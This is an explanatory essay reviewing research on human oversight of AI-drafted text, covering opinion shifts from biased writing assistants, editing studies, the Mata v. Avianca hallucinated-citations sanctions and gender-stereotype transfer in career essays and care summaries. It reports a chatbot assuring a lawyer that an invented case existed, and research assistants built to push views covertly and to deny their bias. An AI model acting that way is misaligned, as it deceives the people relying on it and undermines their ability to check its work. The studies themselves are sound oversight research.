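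The second experiment provides stronger evidence about individuals, because the researchers had recorded its 1,097 participants' opinions weeks earlier. People again moved towards the AI's side, this time on topics such as fracking and votes for people with criminal convictions, while the comparison group did not. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor telling them afterwards made a difference. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said "nothing helped." About three-quarters of those who saw the AI's suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

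These results extend an earlier experiment with 1,506 people, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). An assistant that argued for or against social media changed both what people wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards. In both projects the researchers built in the bias, so the size of the shift does not apply to an ordinary drafting tool. It is also unknown how long the shift lasts, because Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only the short-term effect.

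Researchers also don't yet know why this happens. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their stated opinion to match what they have written, infer their opinion from their own text, or have the AI's arguments freshest in mind. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with AI, fits the last explanation. It describes writers who stop searching their memory for ideas and instead evaluate and develop the ones on the screen.

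A writer's approval of an AI paragraph is harder to interpret if reading it changes her opinion. Suppose she rates her opinion at 60 out of 100, reads an AI paragraph that argues for a position at 70, and is persuaded to move to 68. She may then be telling the truth when she says the paragraph reflects her opinion. She has not overlooked or accepted a distortion, because she is comparing the paragraph with an opinion it has already changed. Röttger and colleagues could test for this by asking writers to rate their opinions again after the edit.

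Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study did the same and still left most of the AI's text unchanged. Writing first may protect a person's opinion better than it protects the text, but neither project compared it with seeing the AI's version first.

### What a count of edits leaves out

An experiment on scientific writing gives some reasons not to treat the 23% editing rate as proof that most writers barely looked. Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, recorded every keystroke as 297 people with a background in computer science edited abstracts, the short summaries at the start of research papers. Some edited the original abstracts of papers from leading conferences, and others edited versions that GPT-4o had written from the same papers. Only some knew whether a person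 or an AI had written the text. Three reviewers then compared each edited abstract with the published original. An editor could earn a $15 bonus if at least two reviewers accepted the edited abstract, so the editors had a reason to take care.

| Abstract's author | Did editors know? | Average characters changed | Accepted by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No | 310 | 73.0% |
| AI | No | 245 | 70.6% |
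| Human | Yes | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI | Yes | 211 | 77.3% |

When editors did not know the source, they changed an estimated 63 fewer characters in the AI abstracts than in the human ones. They also found the AI abstracts more readable, and people who found an abstract readable edited it less. But editors with doctorates changed the AI abstracts more than the human ones. Hazra and colleagues suggest that experienced writers recognise the quirks of AI prose, while less experienced ones mistake its fluency for quality.

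That may well be right, but heavier editing did not necessarily improve the abstracts. People made the most changes to the human-written abstracts, which had already appeared in published papers, so they were evidently rewriting to suit their own taste as much as fixing faults. Reviewers accepted abstracts from the two sources at about the same rate, so the AI text may have needed only the lighter edits it received. The researchers planted no errors, so the experiment cannot show whether editors with doctorates would have caught more of them.

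Knowing that AI had written an abstract did not lead people to edit it more. They changed an average of 211 characters when they knew and 245 when they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Hazra and colleagues conclude that editors made more extensive edits to AI abstracts when they knew the source, but the average in their own data was lower when editors knew. Editors who were willing to use AI changed noticeably less when they knew.

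This doesn't match what people say about themselves. In *Human or machine*, a study of people revising translations, 93.3% of the 60 participants agreed that they check a text more carefully if they believe AI produced it. They may overestimate how carefully they check, or they may check more carefully but make no more changes because they find nothing else wrong.

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, similarly point out that office workers who use AI text without editing it may still have thought hard about whether to edit. An edit log can't capture this, so they surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week. The participants described 936 tasks and reported thinking critically in 59% of them. Some had compared the output with official guidelines or searched the web, and one researcher had toned down boastful language that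 ChatGPT had put into a paper's abstract, the kind of overconfidence that the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study mostly let pass.

People who were more confident that the AI could do a task were less likely to report thinking critically about it. The odds of reporting critical thinking fell by about half with each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale. For example, if people at one level of confidence reported critical thinking in 60% of tasks, those one level higher would do so in about 43%. The odds were about 30% higher with each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task. The difference between editors with and without doctorates fits this pattern, although Hazra and colleagues measured education rather than self-confidence.

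A survey like this cannot show that trusting AI makes people careless. People may be confident in AI mainly for easy tasks that need little thought, and some participants called their tasks trivial. Others said they had no time, didn't know enough to judge the output, or considered checking it somebody else's job. Lee and colleagues also found that participants sometimes confused using less effort with thinking less critically. Participants also couldn't report errors they had never noticed.

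Röttger and colleagues' method could be adapted to measure directly how often writers catch arguments they disagree with. Before seeing the AI paragraph, writers could mark the arguments for their own side that they reject. A supporter of a fuel tax, for example, might accept the argument about pollution but reject the one about raising money. The model would then include one of the rejected arguments in the paragraph, and the catch rate would be the share of writers who removed it. A writer who deleted only that sentence would count as careful.

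## Court filings with invented citations

A court decision either exists or doesn't, whereas how extreme a paragraph makes its writer sound is a matter of degree. Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, usually by volume and page, so anyone with a legal database can look one up in a minute or two. Lawyers learn to check citations as students, and a judge can punish whoever signs a false filing. If trained people with a lot to lose reliably catch errors that are quick to check, invented cases should rarely reach a court.

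An LLM easily produces citations to invented cases, because a plausible case name, volume and page number are a likely continuation of a legal argument. Lawyers and researchers call these inventions hallucinations. Some reach courts, and the record of one early incident is detailed enough to trace how they got past each person who could have stopped them.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) describes what Mata's lawyers did next.

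In January 2023, Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because Mata had missed the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused that time limit. He had always practised in state courts and didn't know this area of law. His firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT. He had heard about it from his family and the press and thought it was a "super search engine".

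Schwartz first asked the chatbot to argue his side, and it answered in general terms without citing any cases. When he asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, it made cases up. He had only summaries and excerpts. He confirmed two of the chatbot's cases through the firm's research service, but he couldn't find the full text of *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. Castel could not tell whether this search came before the first filing or the second. Either way, Schwartz later submitted the case to the court without mentioning the failed search.

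Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief, under penalty of perjury. LoDuca read it for "flow" and for large grammatical errors. He did not look up any of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, who had been his colleague for more than 25 years.

The firm filed the brief on 1 March. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven of them. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it and thought the cases might be unpublished or hard to get. Castel then searched for the cases himself, failed to find several, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. Schwartz prepared an affidavit with the chatbot's excerpts attached and took it to LoDuca, who looked it over and signed it. According to the affidavit, there was one decision of the nine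 that they could not find.

Even the excerpts should have made a reader suspicious. *Varghese* began as a claim over one man's death and became another man's complaint that he couldn't board an overbooked flight. Castel called the opinion's legal analysis "gibberish". Another invented decision cited itself as a precedent.

Schwartz first admitted on 25 May that the cases were bogus, after Castel had ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be punished. Schwartz later said he had also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and been told that it did "indeed exist".

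Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, and held their firm jointly responsible. He wrote that the record would look quite different if they had told the truth soon after the warning in March. The sanctions in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, include letters to Mata and to each judge whom the chatbot had falsely named as the author of an opinion. Invented cases are evidently hard to keep out of filings, even for people who are watching for them. The lawyers who represented Schwartz and the firm in the sanctions proceedings accidentally cited three of the invented cases as authorities in their own brief, then corrected the mistake.

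### What the database counts

Willison (2025), who wrote about *Mata* when it happened, recalled hoping that the publicity would stop other lawyers from making the same mistake. Two years after *Mata*, a database of similar cases had 116 entries.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, started that database in April 2025. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly counts for 2026 are 462, 435, 376 and, so far in the fourth quarter, 117. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200, although late additions could raise the figure. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

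*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) points out that most of these cases involve people representing themselves, so the total is a poor guide to how often trained reviewers fail. But some involve lawyers. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises a search that found at least 25 affected cases there this year. Its cases include a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, in which a barrister based an argument on a ruling that AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) describes a separate British tracker that has reached 100 cases, some of them only suspected.

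None of these totals is an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers draft with AI and some invented citations are never counted. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It therefore omits invented citations that nobody noticed and those that lawyers withdrew before the judge had reason to write about them.

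The counts can also rise or fall for reasons unrelated to how carefully people check. Judges might look up more citations than they used to, or might stop mentioning invented ones once they become routine. Charlotin relies partly on referrals, and his coverage is best for the United States, where court information is more accessible.

The decline in 2026 is still encouraging, because the use of AI seems to have grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms over the summer) used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Fewer reported cases despite wider use would suggest that a smaller share of AI-assisted filings contain invented citations. The reason could be better drafts, better reviewing or both.

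UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, in which legal research systems that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. These figures describe answers that no lawyer had reviewed, and the products may have improved since. Researchers could estimate how many invented cases reach a court by looking up every citation in a random sample of filings. To estimate how often lawyers catch invented cases before filing, they would also need the earlier drafts, which law firms would be reluctant to share.

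### Filings that several lawyers handled

In a Delaware case, as in *Mata*, a lawyer who was entitled to file put his name to research that other people had done. He was acting as local counsel, a lawyer admitted in a court who can file documents there for lawyers from elsewhere. Courts often require outside lawyers to work with one. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge found that he and two other lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief containing authorities that AI had invented. The local counsel said that he had received the brief at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on the other two lawyers only.

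Large firms, which have enough staff for several rounds of review, have also let invented material through. LawFuel's *BigLaw AI Blunder* (2026) reports that the international firm Pinsent Masons referred itself to the solicitors' regulator in England and Wales after hallucinations turned up in a court case. Three of its solicitors also face referral. In Delaware's Chancery Court, a lawyer at Richards Layton & Finger had to pay $2,500 for failing to verify a brief with AI-generated errors, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*. The judge decided not to penalise the firm, whereas Castel had held Schwartz and LoDuca's firm jointly responsible. A firm has more reason to organise proper checks if it expects to share the penalty.

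A second reviewer helps only if they also check the citations. Suppose two lawyers each independently catch 60% of invented citations. The first misses 40%, the second misses 40% of those, and 16% reach the court. If the second lawyer reads only for style, as LoDuca did, 40% reach the court. If the first lawyer also takes less care because a colleague will read the brief, and catches only 30%, then 70% reach the court, which is more than if one careful lawyer had reviewed it alone. There is some reason to worry about this, because a second crew member did not reduce either kind of error in Skitka's flight task.

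### Checking as a trade between effort and benefit

One account of overreliance treats it as a choice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the cost of checking, mostly mental effort and time, against what they expect to gain from it. They may do this without being aware of it. In a simplified form, and assuming that a check always finds the error, checking is worthwhile if:

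perceived chance of an error × loss if the error goes out > cost of checking

Suppose a brief has ten citations and each takes three minutes to look up. At $300 an hour, checking them all costs $150. If a lawyer believes that 2% of such briefs contain an invented case, and that submitting one would cost her $10,000, she should check, because the expected saving is $200. A penalty of that size is realistic. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a judge who barred a lawyer from a case and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs.

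If she assumes a colleague has already removed nine out of ten invented cases, the expected saving drops to $20, and she may decide to sign. If she believes the tool can't invent a case at all, she expects to save nothing, however large the penalty.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. When participants saw only the suggested exit, they accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, where they could easily trace the route themselves.

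Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route crossed a wall. The highlighting made no clear difference in the small and medium mazes, but in the largest ones people who saw it accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information but were harder to follow. In further experiments, explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to check. In another experiment, with 114 people, overreliance fell as the reward for a correct answer rose.

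These results are good evidence that the effort of checking matters when people know the system makes mistakes, as the participants did after seeing the AI fail during practice. The maze tasks involved no deadlines, colleagues or reputations, so the experiments can't show how much effort matters compared with those pressures.

The emissions experiment with 2,784 participants, which Bengio and colleagues cite, concerns the effort of correcting an error rather than the effort of checking for one. Having to type in the right value discouraged corrections, but participants only had to do this after deciding that a figure was wrong. Checking the figure against the table took the same effort either way. Beck and colleagues suggest giving the two jobs to different people, so that whoever checks a figure doesn't have to correct it.

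They also offered half the participants a bonus of £0.75 for finishing in the most accurate 10%, and it made no meaningful difference. This seems to conflict with the maze result, but the bonus was small, most people could not win it, and many of the errors that participants missed required an understanding of the rules. A bonus can motivate people to check again, but that doesn't help if they lack the knowledge to recognize the error. Lawyers know how to look up a citation, so the threat of a penalty should work better on them, provided they think an error is possible.

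### Effort, ignorance, deadlines and trust in colleagues

The effort of checking doesn't explain *Mata* very well. Schwartz's limited access to federal cases made checking harder, but he knew of free websites where he could enter a citation and read the decision. He searched for *Varghese*, an invented case, and couldn't find it, but cited it anyway. In Jovchevski and colleagues' terms, this is the strong form of automation bias.

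Schwartz's ignorance of the tool explains more. He testified that he "just never thought it could be made up". Someone who believes that would take a missing case for a gap in the database. But Castel did not believe that Schwartz still thought so in late April, after Avianca's lawyers and the court had both failed to find the cases. Lawyers facing punishment also have a reason to claim ignorance, since it sounds better than carelessness.

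In 2026, one of four lawyers fined by US courts still said that he or she hadn't known AI could invent cases, according to Toyo Keizai Online's *裁判でAIを使ったアメリカの弁護士4人に｢罰金｣処分* (2026). People may also fail to realise that they are using AI-generated material. A Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) says a senior prosecutor in England cited an invented case to the High Court, apparently taken from an AI response generated during an internet search. Someone who knows that chatbots invent cases could still copy one from search results.

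Beck and colleagues have some evidence that people's beliefs about AI affect how well they check its work. A week before the task, 1,230 of their participants answered questions about their attitudes to AI. Those with a less favourable view caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more of the right ones. The researchers did not assign these attitudes, so sceptical people might have done better for some other reason. Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start of the task did not make people noticeably better at catching later errors, so one embarrassing headline about another law firm may not change how lawyers check either.

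Time pressure affected the local counsel in Delaware, if his account is accurate. But it's a weak explanation for *Mata*, where the lawyers got an extra month for the first filing and another week for the second.

Trust in a colleague is the most convincing explanation for LoDuca's failure to catch the invented cases. He signed the filing without searching for them. This resembles the weak form of automation bias, but he was deferring to Schwartz, not a machine, and would probably have signed just as readily if a careless trainee had invented the cases. Some failures to catch AI errors are therefore ordinary failures of supervision. A warning about chatbots would not have helped much unless it had also prompted LoDuca to ask where the research came from.

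These explanations all fit the cost-benefit formula. Ignorance and trust lower the perceived chance of an error, and a deadline makes each minute of checking harder to spare. The formula is useful for comparing the cases, but they don't test it well because it can explain almost any of them. The maze experiments are a better test because the researchers changed how much effort checking took and measured the effect.

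Effort is a better explanation once somebody has found the error, because a lawyer then has to correct it. Schwartz would have had to admit the mistake to a judge and give up most of the authority for his argument. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes an easier correction in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. The defendants complained that the plaintiffs' brief contained made-up quotations and legal propositions. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the brief with AI without verifying the citations, and filed a new version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Masnick, in *ai hallucinations*, reports a worse example from June 2026, in which lawyers for a US campaign group replaced a brief that cited fake cases with one that cited more of them.

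False descriptions of real cases also take longer to find. A search can show within a minute that *Varghese* doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real decision to find out whether it supports an argument. According to Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), made-up citations were the most common type of incident up to mid-December 2025, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations. That ranking may partly reflect which errors are easiest to catch. Opponents and judges have limited time too, so the misdescribed cases that lawyers miss are probably also the most likely to stay out of the database.

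### Opponents and judges as a second check

Avianca's lawyers exposed the invented cases because discrediting each one helped their client, and the judge then had his own reason to search for them. Courts sometimes make the lawyer at fault pay for this work. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations.

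This check is expensive, comes late, and works less well when the opponent has no lawyer or too little time. Most AI drafts still get far less scrutiny. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, doctors missed two-thirds of the flawed replies. The next reader would have been a patient, who had asked the question because she didn't know the answer and could hardly have caught the errors as Avianca's lawyers did.

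## Career essays: how gender stereotypes pass from an AI assistant into students' writing

The invented cases in *Mata* were easy to disprove once somebody searched for them, but a draft that treats a person unfairly may contain nothing that a search could disprove.

Suppose a manager at the invented housing association asks the drafting tool for a reference for Laura, who reorganised the repairs rota and trained two new colleagues. The draft describes her as warm, cooperative and generous with her time. The manager agrees with every word and signs. The tool might have used the same notes to describe a man called Mark as a driven organiser who rebuilt the repairs rota. If so, Laura's letter is a discriminatory draft, one that describes or treats a person differently because of gender, race or a similar characteristic. The manager can't see this because there is no letter for Mark to compare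 with Laura's.

A manager who knows Laura's work might still notice that the rota is missing and add it. That would improve the letter, but it wouldn't show whether there was discrimination, since the tool may leave out half of everybody's achievements.

### Comparing drafts made from the same facts

A paired test provides the missing comparison. Researchers prepare two versions of the same facts that differ only in the person's gender, race or name, generate drafts from both and compare them. The method is older than LLMs. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) recounts that labour economists studied hiring with résumés that were identical except for the names, and that those with White-sounding names drew more replies than those with Black-sounding names.

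Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, gives the standard behind such tests, which computer scientists call counterfactual fairness. In a simplified form, for every possible output:

probability of the output, given these facts and a woman = probability of the output, given these facts and a man

The standard refers to probabilities because an LLM can produce different text from the same request. Even two letters about Laura would differ, so comparing one letter about her with one about Mark gives very little evidence of discrimination. A tool discriminates if the letters differ by gender on average over many pairs.

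In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) applied the method to reference letters. They took biographies from Wikipedia, made a male and a female version of each, and had ChatGPT write 6,028 letters from them. In one pair, ChatGPT described the woman as "great to work with" and the man as "a standout in the industry".

The researchers picked that example by hand, but the full set of letters showed the same tendency. Letters about men had a larger share of agentic sentences, which describe someone as leading, achieving or acting independently. Letters about women had more communal sentences, which describe warmth, helping and cooperation. Earlier research found a similar pattern in references written by people, and also found that readers consider someone described in agentic terms more employable.

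The difference was modest. The published statistics imply an average of about a quarter of a standard deviation, and a sample of thousands of letters makes even a small difference easy to detect. The version of ChatGPT used is also very old now.

### The career-essay experiment

In the study by Wan and colleagues, software wrote the whole letter. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an assistant's stereotypes also get into text that people write themselves. They asked 123 undergraduates at one university, most of them close to graduating, to write a career plan for a fictitious recent graduate. The plan had to recommend a career and describe the graduate's strengths, preferred way of working and likely difficulties.

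Each student received one of four biographies, in either a male or a female version. The two versions differed only in the name and pronouns. Every biography contained two agentic and two communal experiences. In one, the graduate had won a regional hackathon, run a pitch competition, helped rural women build confidence in English and held weekly check-ins for students during exams.

The researchers randomly assigned 40 students to write without AI, 41 to use a neutral assistant and 42 to use a biased one. Both assistants were the same model, Llama 3.3, with different hidden instructions. The biased assistant's instructions described men as naturally ambitious and suited to leadership, and women as naturally warm and suited to collaborative roles. The researchers also instructed it to suggest stereotyped jobs and to deny being biased if asked. They instructed the neutral assistant to avoid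 stereotypes and suggest careers based only on experience, skills and interests. An ordinary office tool may not have such an explicit instruction against bias.

Students worked in a laboratory without access to other AI tools. Those with an assistant had to send it at least three messages, but they wrote the final text themselves.

To measure the result, Hossain and colleagues used a program that labels each sentence as agentic or communal, and had labelled about 92% of test sentences correctly. An essay's agency score is:

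agency score = agentic sentences ÷ all sentences

An essay with 12 agentic sentences out of 20 scores 0.6. The gap is the average score of essays about men minus the average for essays about women.

Before involving any students, the researchers had the assistant write 1,600 essays alone. With the biased instructions, its essays averaged 0.631 for men and 0.288 for women:

gap = 0.631 − 0.288 = 0.343

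With the biased instructions, a 20-sentence essay would have about 13 agentic sentences if it were about a man and six if it were about a woman. With the neutral instructions, the average agency scores were 0.610 for men and 0.591 for women, a difference that could be due to chance. The biased instructions hardly changed the essays about men but halved the agency score of those about women.

The students' essays followed the same pattern:

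| Students' assistance | Essays about men | Essays about women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.117 |
| Neutral assistant | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.032 |
| Biased assistant | 0.723 | 0.481 | 0.242 |

Women's scores were clearly lower with the biased assistant than with either alternative, while men's scores did not differ reliably between the groups. This is good evidence that the stereotypes reached the students' writing.

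Hossain and colleagues conclude that the biased assistant produced a significantly larger gap than either the neutral assistant or writing without AI. The difference from the neutral assistant is large enough to support this, but the evidence for the difference from writing without AI is weaker. That difference was only 0.125, and the published averages and spreads imply a plausible range from about −0.02 to 0.27, which includes zero. With roughly 20 essays about each gender in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects.

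The gap among students who used the assistant was about 70% of the assistant's. That figure may overstate how much of the bias passed through, because students without AI also had a gap, of 0.117. If that is the right baseline, the assistant widened the students' gap by a little over a third of the size of its own.

The gap was smallest among students who used the neutral assistant, so a well-instructed tool might reduce the stereotyping that people bring to a task. However, the difference from writing without AI could easily be due to chance. Most of the narrowing also came from less agentic essays about men, while scores for essays about women rose by only 0.012. A woman competing with men for a job might benefit from more equal descriptions, even though her own letter would be much the same.

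### Which jobs the students suggested

Essays can describe a man and a woman in the same tone but recommend engineering to one and social work to the other. Hossain and colleagues therefore also looked up each recommended job in US employment statistics. They counted a job as stereotypically female if more than 60% of its workers were women, and as stereotypically male if more than 60% were men. Social work counted as female, software development as male, and photography as neither. They then calculated the share of essays in which the job's stereotype matched the graduate's gender.

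With the biased assistant, 30 of 42 essays (71%) matched, compared with 18 of 40 (45%) without AI and 16 of 41 (39%) with the neutral assistant. The biased group differed clearly from the other two, and the result held when the researchers moved the cut-off to 55% or 65%.

A tool that ignores gender will not score zero on this measure. When the neutral assistant wrote essays alone, it recommended stereotypically male jobs to 67.5% of the men and the same share of the women. Its matching rate was still 35%, almost entirely because each man who was recommended a stereotypically male job counted as a match.

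When students used the biased assistant, 70% of their essays about women recommended a stereotypically female job, compared with 15% when they used the neutral one. With the neutral assistant, the essays recommended stereotypically male jobs for 60% of the women and 62% of the men. That is close to equal treatment, though it might also reflect a tendency to push everyone towards management and engineering.

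Some of the labels are debatable too. The researchers matched most of the 56 suggested jobs to official categories by hand, and they placed "politician" with managers of social and community services, so it counted as stereotypically female. A few odd labels would not explain the difference between 70% and 15%, but US statistics may be a poor guide to what students elsewhere consider a woman's job.

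### What the students could have noticed

After the task, students could answer an optional question about whether they had noticed anything unusual in the AI's suggestions. Nobody in either group reported anything. On average, students with the biased assistant rated its influence on their career recommendation at 3.5 out of 5, compared with 3.7 for students with the neutral one.

Some students may have noticed a problem and not bothered to write it down. But each student wrote about only one graduate and couldn't see what the assistant would have suggested for the other gender. A student who read that a young woman would make an excellent teacher had little reason to object, especially as her biography mentioned helping others.

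Students could also have caught part of the problem by checking the essay against the biography. Hossain and colleagues describe essays about women that left out the agentic experiences, and a student who reread the biography could have seen that the hackathon was missing. But a writer can't include everything, and whether the hackathon belonged in the essay is a matter of judgement. Each omission looks reasonable alone, so a reader would have to compare many essays to see that the ones about women keep leaving out the same kind of experience.

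The researchers built in the bias, so the experiment shows that stereotypes can pass from an assistant to a writer but not how often they do in ordinary use. The bias was also very strong. The gap in the assistant's own essays, relative to the normal variation between texts, was about seven times the gap in the ChatGPT letters that Wan and colleagues studied. This comparison is rough because the two projects measured different kinds of text, but a milder bias would probably have affected the students less.

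Nearly three-quarters of the students were men. The gap with the biased assistant was about as large among the men alone (0.264), but the study included too few women to show whether they responded differently. The students also had to compose their own essays. An office worker who starts from a finished draft might keep more of its wording, as the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study did when they left most AI paragraphs unedited.

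### Experiments that found less transfer

Wambsganss, Su and colleagues (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models*. They had 231 students write reviews of business plans in German, some with suggestions from GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and others without an LLM. They measured how often words appeared near male or female terms, and found no significant difference between the groups.

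The suggestions, however, contained no measurable gender bias to transfer. The business plan was about ski instruction, which gave little reason to describe men and women differently. The researchers found a strong association between men and careers inside the GPT-2 model, but not in its suggestions. A biased model can therefore produce harmless drafts for some tasks, so an organisation has to test the drafts it uses.

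The results in *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2024) are harder to reconcile with the career essays. Baumler and Daumé asked 414 people to write short stories on a phone, most with a keyboard that suggested the next word. The suggestions followed stereotypes, such as a male president, for some stories and contradicted them for others.

Stereotyped suggestions did not significantly change the characters' genders compared with no suggestions. Suggestions against the stereotype changed some stories, but not enough to reverse the pattern. Without suggestions, people wrote about 15 male presidents for every female one. When the keyboard suggested only female presidents, they still wrote more than two male presidents for every female one.

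Hossain and colleagues cite this work as showing that biased suggestions increased stereotyped content, which is more than it found. But both results can be right. Male presidents were already so common that stereotyped suggestions could hardly increase them. Career plans written without AI were much less one-sided, which left the assistant more room to influence students. An assistant that discusses a whole career also supplies arguments and examples, while a keyboard suggests one word at a time. No experiment has varied the length of the suggestions while keeping the stereotype the same, so this explanation remains a guess.

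Both experiments show that people bring their own stereotypes to the writing. If an organisation finds a gap in its AI-assisted letters, the tool may therefore not have caused all of it.

### How much current tools differ

Ordinary tools aren't instructed to stereotype, and studies disagree about whether they do. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found no broad gender difference in agentic or communal words in German résumés written by LLMs. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* describes an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran with applications for jobs, loans and medical care that differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference after correction for multiple comparisons.

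Results also depend on the model. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, gave ten recent models short phrases in a child's style, such as phrases about dolls or action figures, and asked them to imagine the writer. Two models assigned stereotypically masculine phrases to girls more often than feminine phrases to boys, three did the opposite, and five showed no significant difference. Imagining a child differs greatly from drafting a reference, but the results give little support to any general claim that AI favours men or women.

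### Summaries of care records

Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, found a similar split between models when they summarised care records. Social workers in England write descriptions of older people's needs, and local authorities have begun using LLMs to summarise these records. A summary that understates a person's needs could affect how much care they receive.

The study used descriptions of 617 older people from a London local authority. Rickman had an LLM rewrite each one with the gender changed, then checked that both versions had the same number of sentences and matching word counts. Rickman left out records that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, since changing the pronouns would have changed the situation. Four models then summarised every version at six maximum lengths, which produced 29,616 summaries.

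Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on any measure, but Google's Gemma did. Gemma's summaries of men's records used about 5% more words for physical health problems and 8% more for mental health problems than its summaries of otherwise identical women's records. The word "disabled" appeared 18 times for men and once for women. "Complex", often in the phrase "complex medical history", appeared 167 times for men and 105 times for women.

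In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19 after a fall, while the woman's referred to "subsequent health complications". Other summaries described women as managing well "despite" their limitations.

A reviewer could easily approve that second summary, because complications did follow the fall. To learn whether models had created such differences by inventing details or omitting them, Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases where a model had added a term that was not in the record. Gemma's summaries of women's records had mostly left problems out.

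A social worker with the full record open could notice that the summary left out the delirium. But summaries are meant to save people from reading the full record, so the next reader may well not open it.

The care summaries also show why an organisation can't judge bias by which gender gets the more flattering description. Calling a woman independent would help her in a reference letter, but in a care record it could mean she doesn't get a home visit. Gemma's summaries were more positive about women by the study's measures of tone, and that positive tone made the women's needs look smaller.

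Rickman did not test whether social workers would have allocated less care after reading the women's summaries. Social workers also meet people in person, which might correct a misleading first impression. Gemma dates from 2024, and the version tested was small. A 5% difference in health words is too slight to notice in a typical summary, but the average may hide a few serious omissions. One missing diagnosis could matter more to the person concerned than hundreds of minor differences in wording.

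### A paired test for an office

An organisation can run a paired test without access to a model's internals. *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* (Mao, Glenn and colleagues, 2026) used just 30 pairs of requests for trainee surgeons' references. The requests in each pair differed only in the applicant's name and pronouns.

Suppose the housing association's tool summarises tenants' applications to move home for health reasons, and a panel reads the summaries to decide who moves first. A suitable test would begin with 40 old applications, excluding any where gender is relevant, such as those involving pregnancy. A member of staff would remove identifying details and make two versions of each application, one about "Mr Smith" and one about "Mrs Smith". A second person would check that nothing else had changed.

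The staff then list eight needs in each application, such as difficulty with stairs or a recent fall. They should do this before generating any summaries, so that the results can't influence what they count. Mao and colleagues compared letters on 32 measures of language. With that many measures, one or two would probably show a "significant" difference by chance even if the tool treated everyone alike. Choosing one main measure in advance avoids this problem.

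Next, the tool produces five summaries of each version, 400 in all, each in a new session with the usual instructions. Someone replaces the names and pronouns with neutral ones and shuffles the summaries, so that gender can't influence the colleague who counts how many of the eight needs each summary mentions. If software does the counting, it needs to be tested for gender bias first, because one of the three programs that Rickman considered for measuring tone gave different scores to the male and female versions of the same original record.

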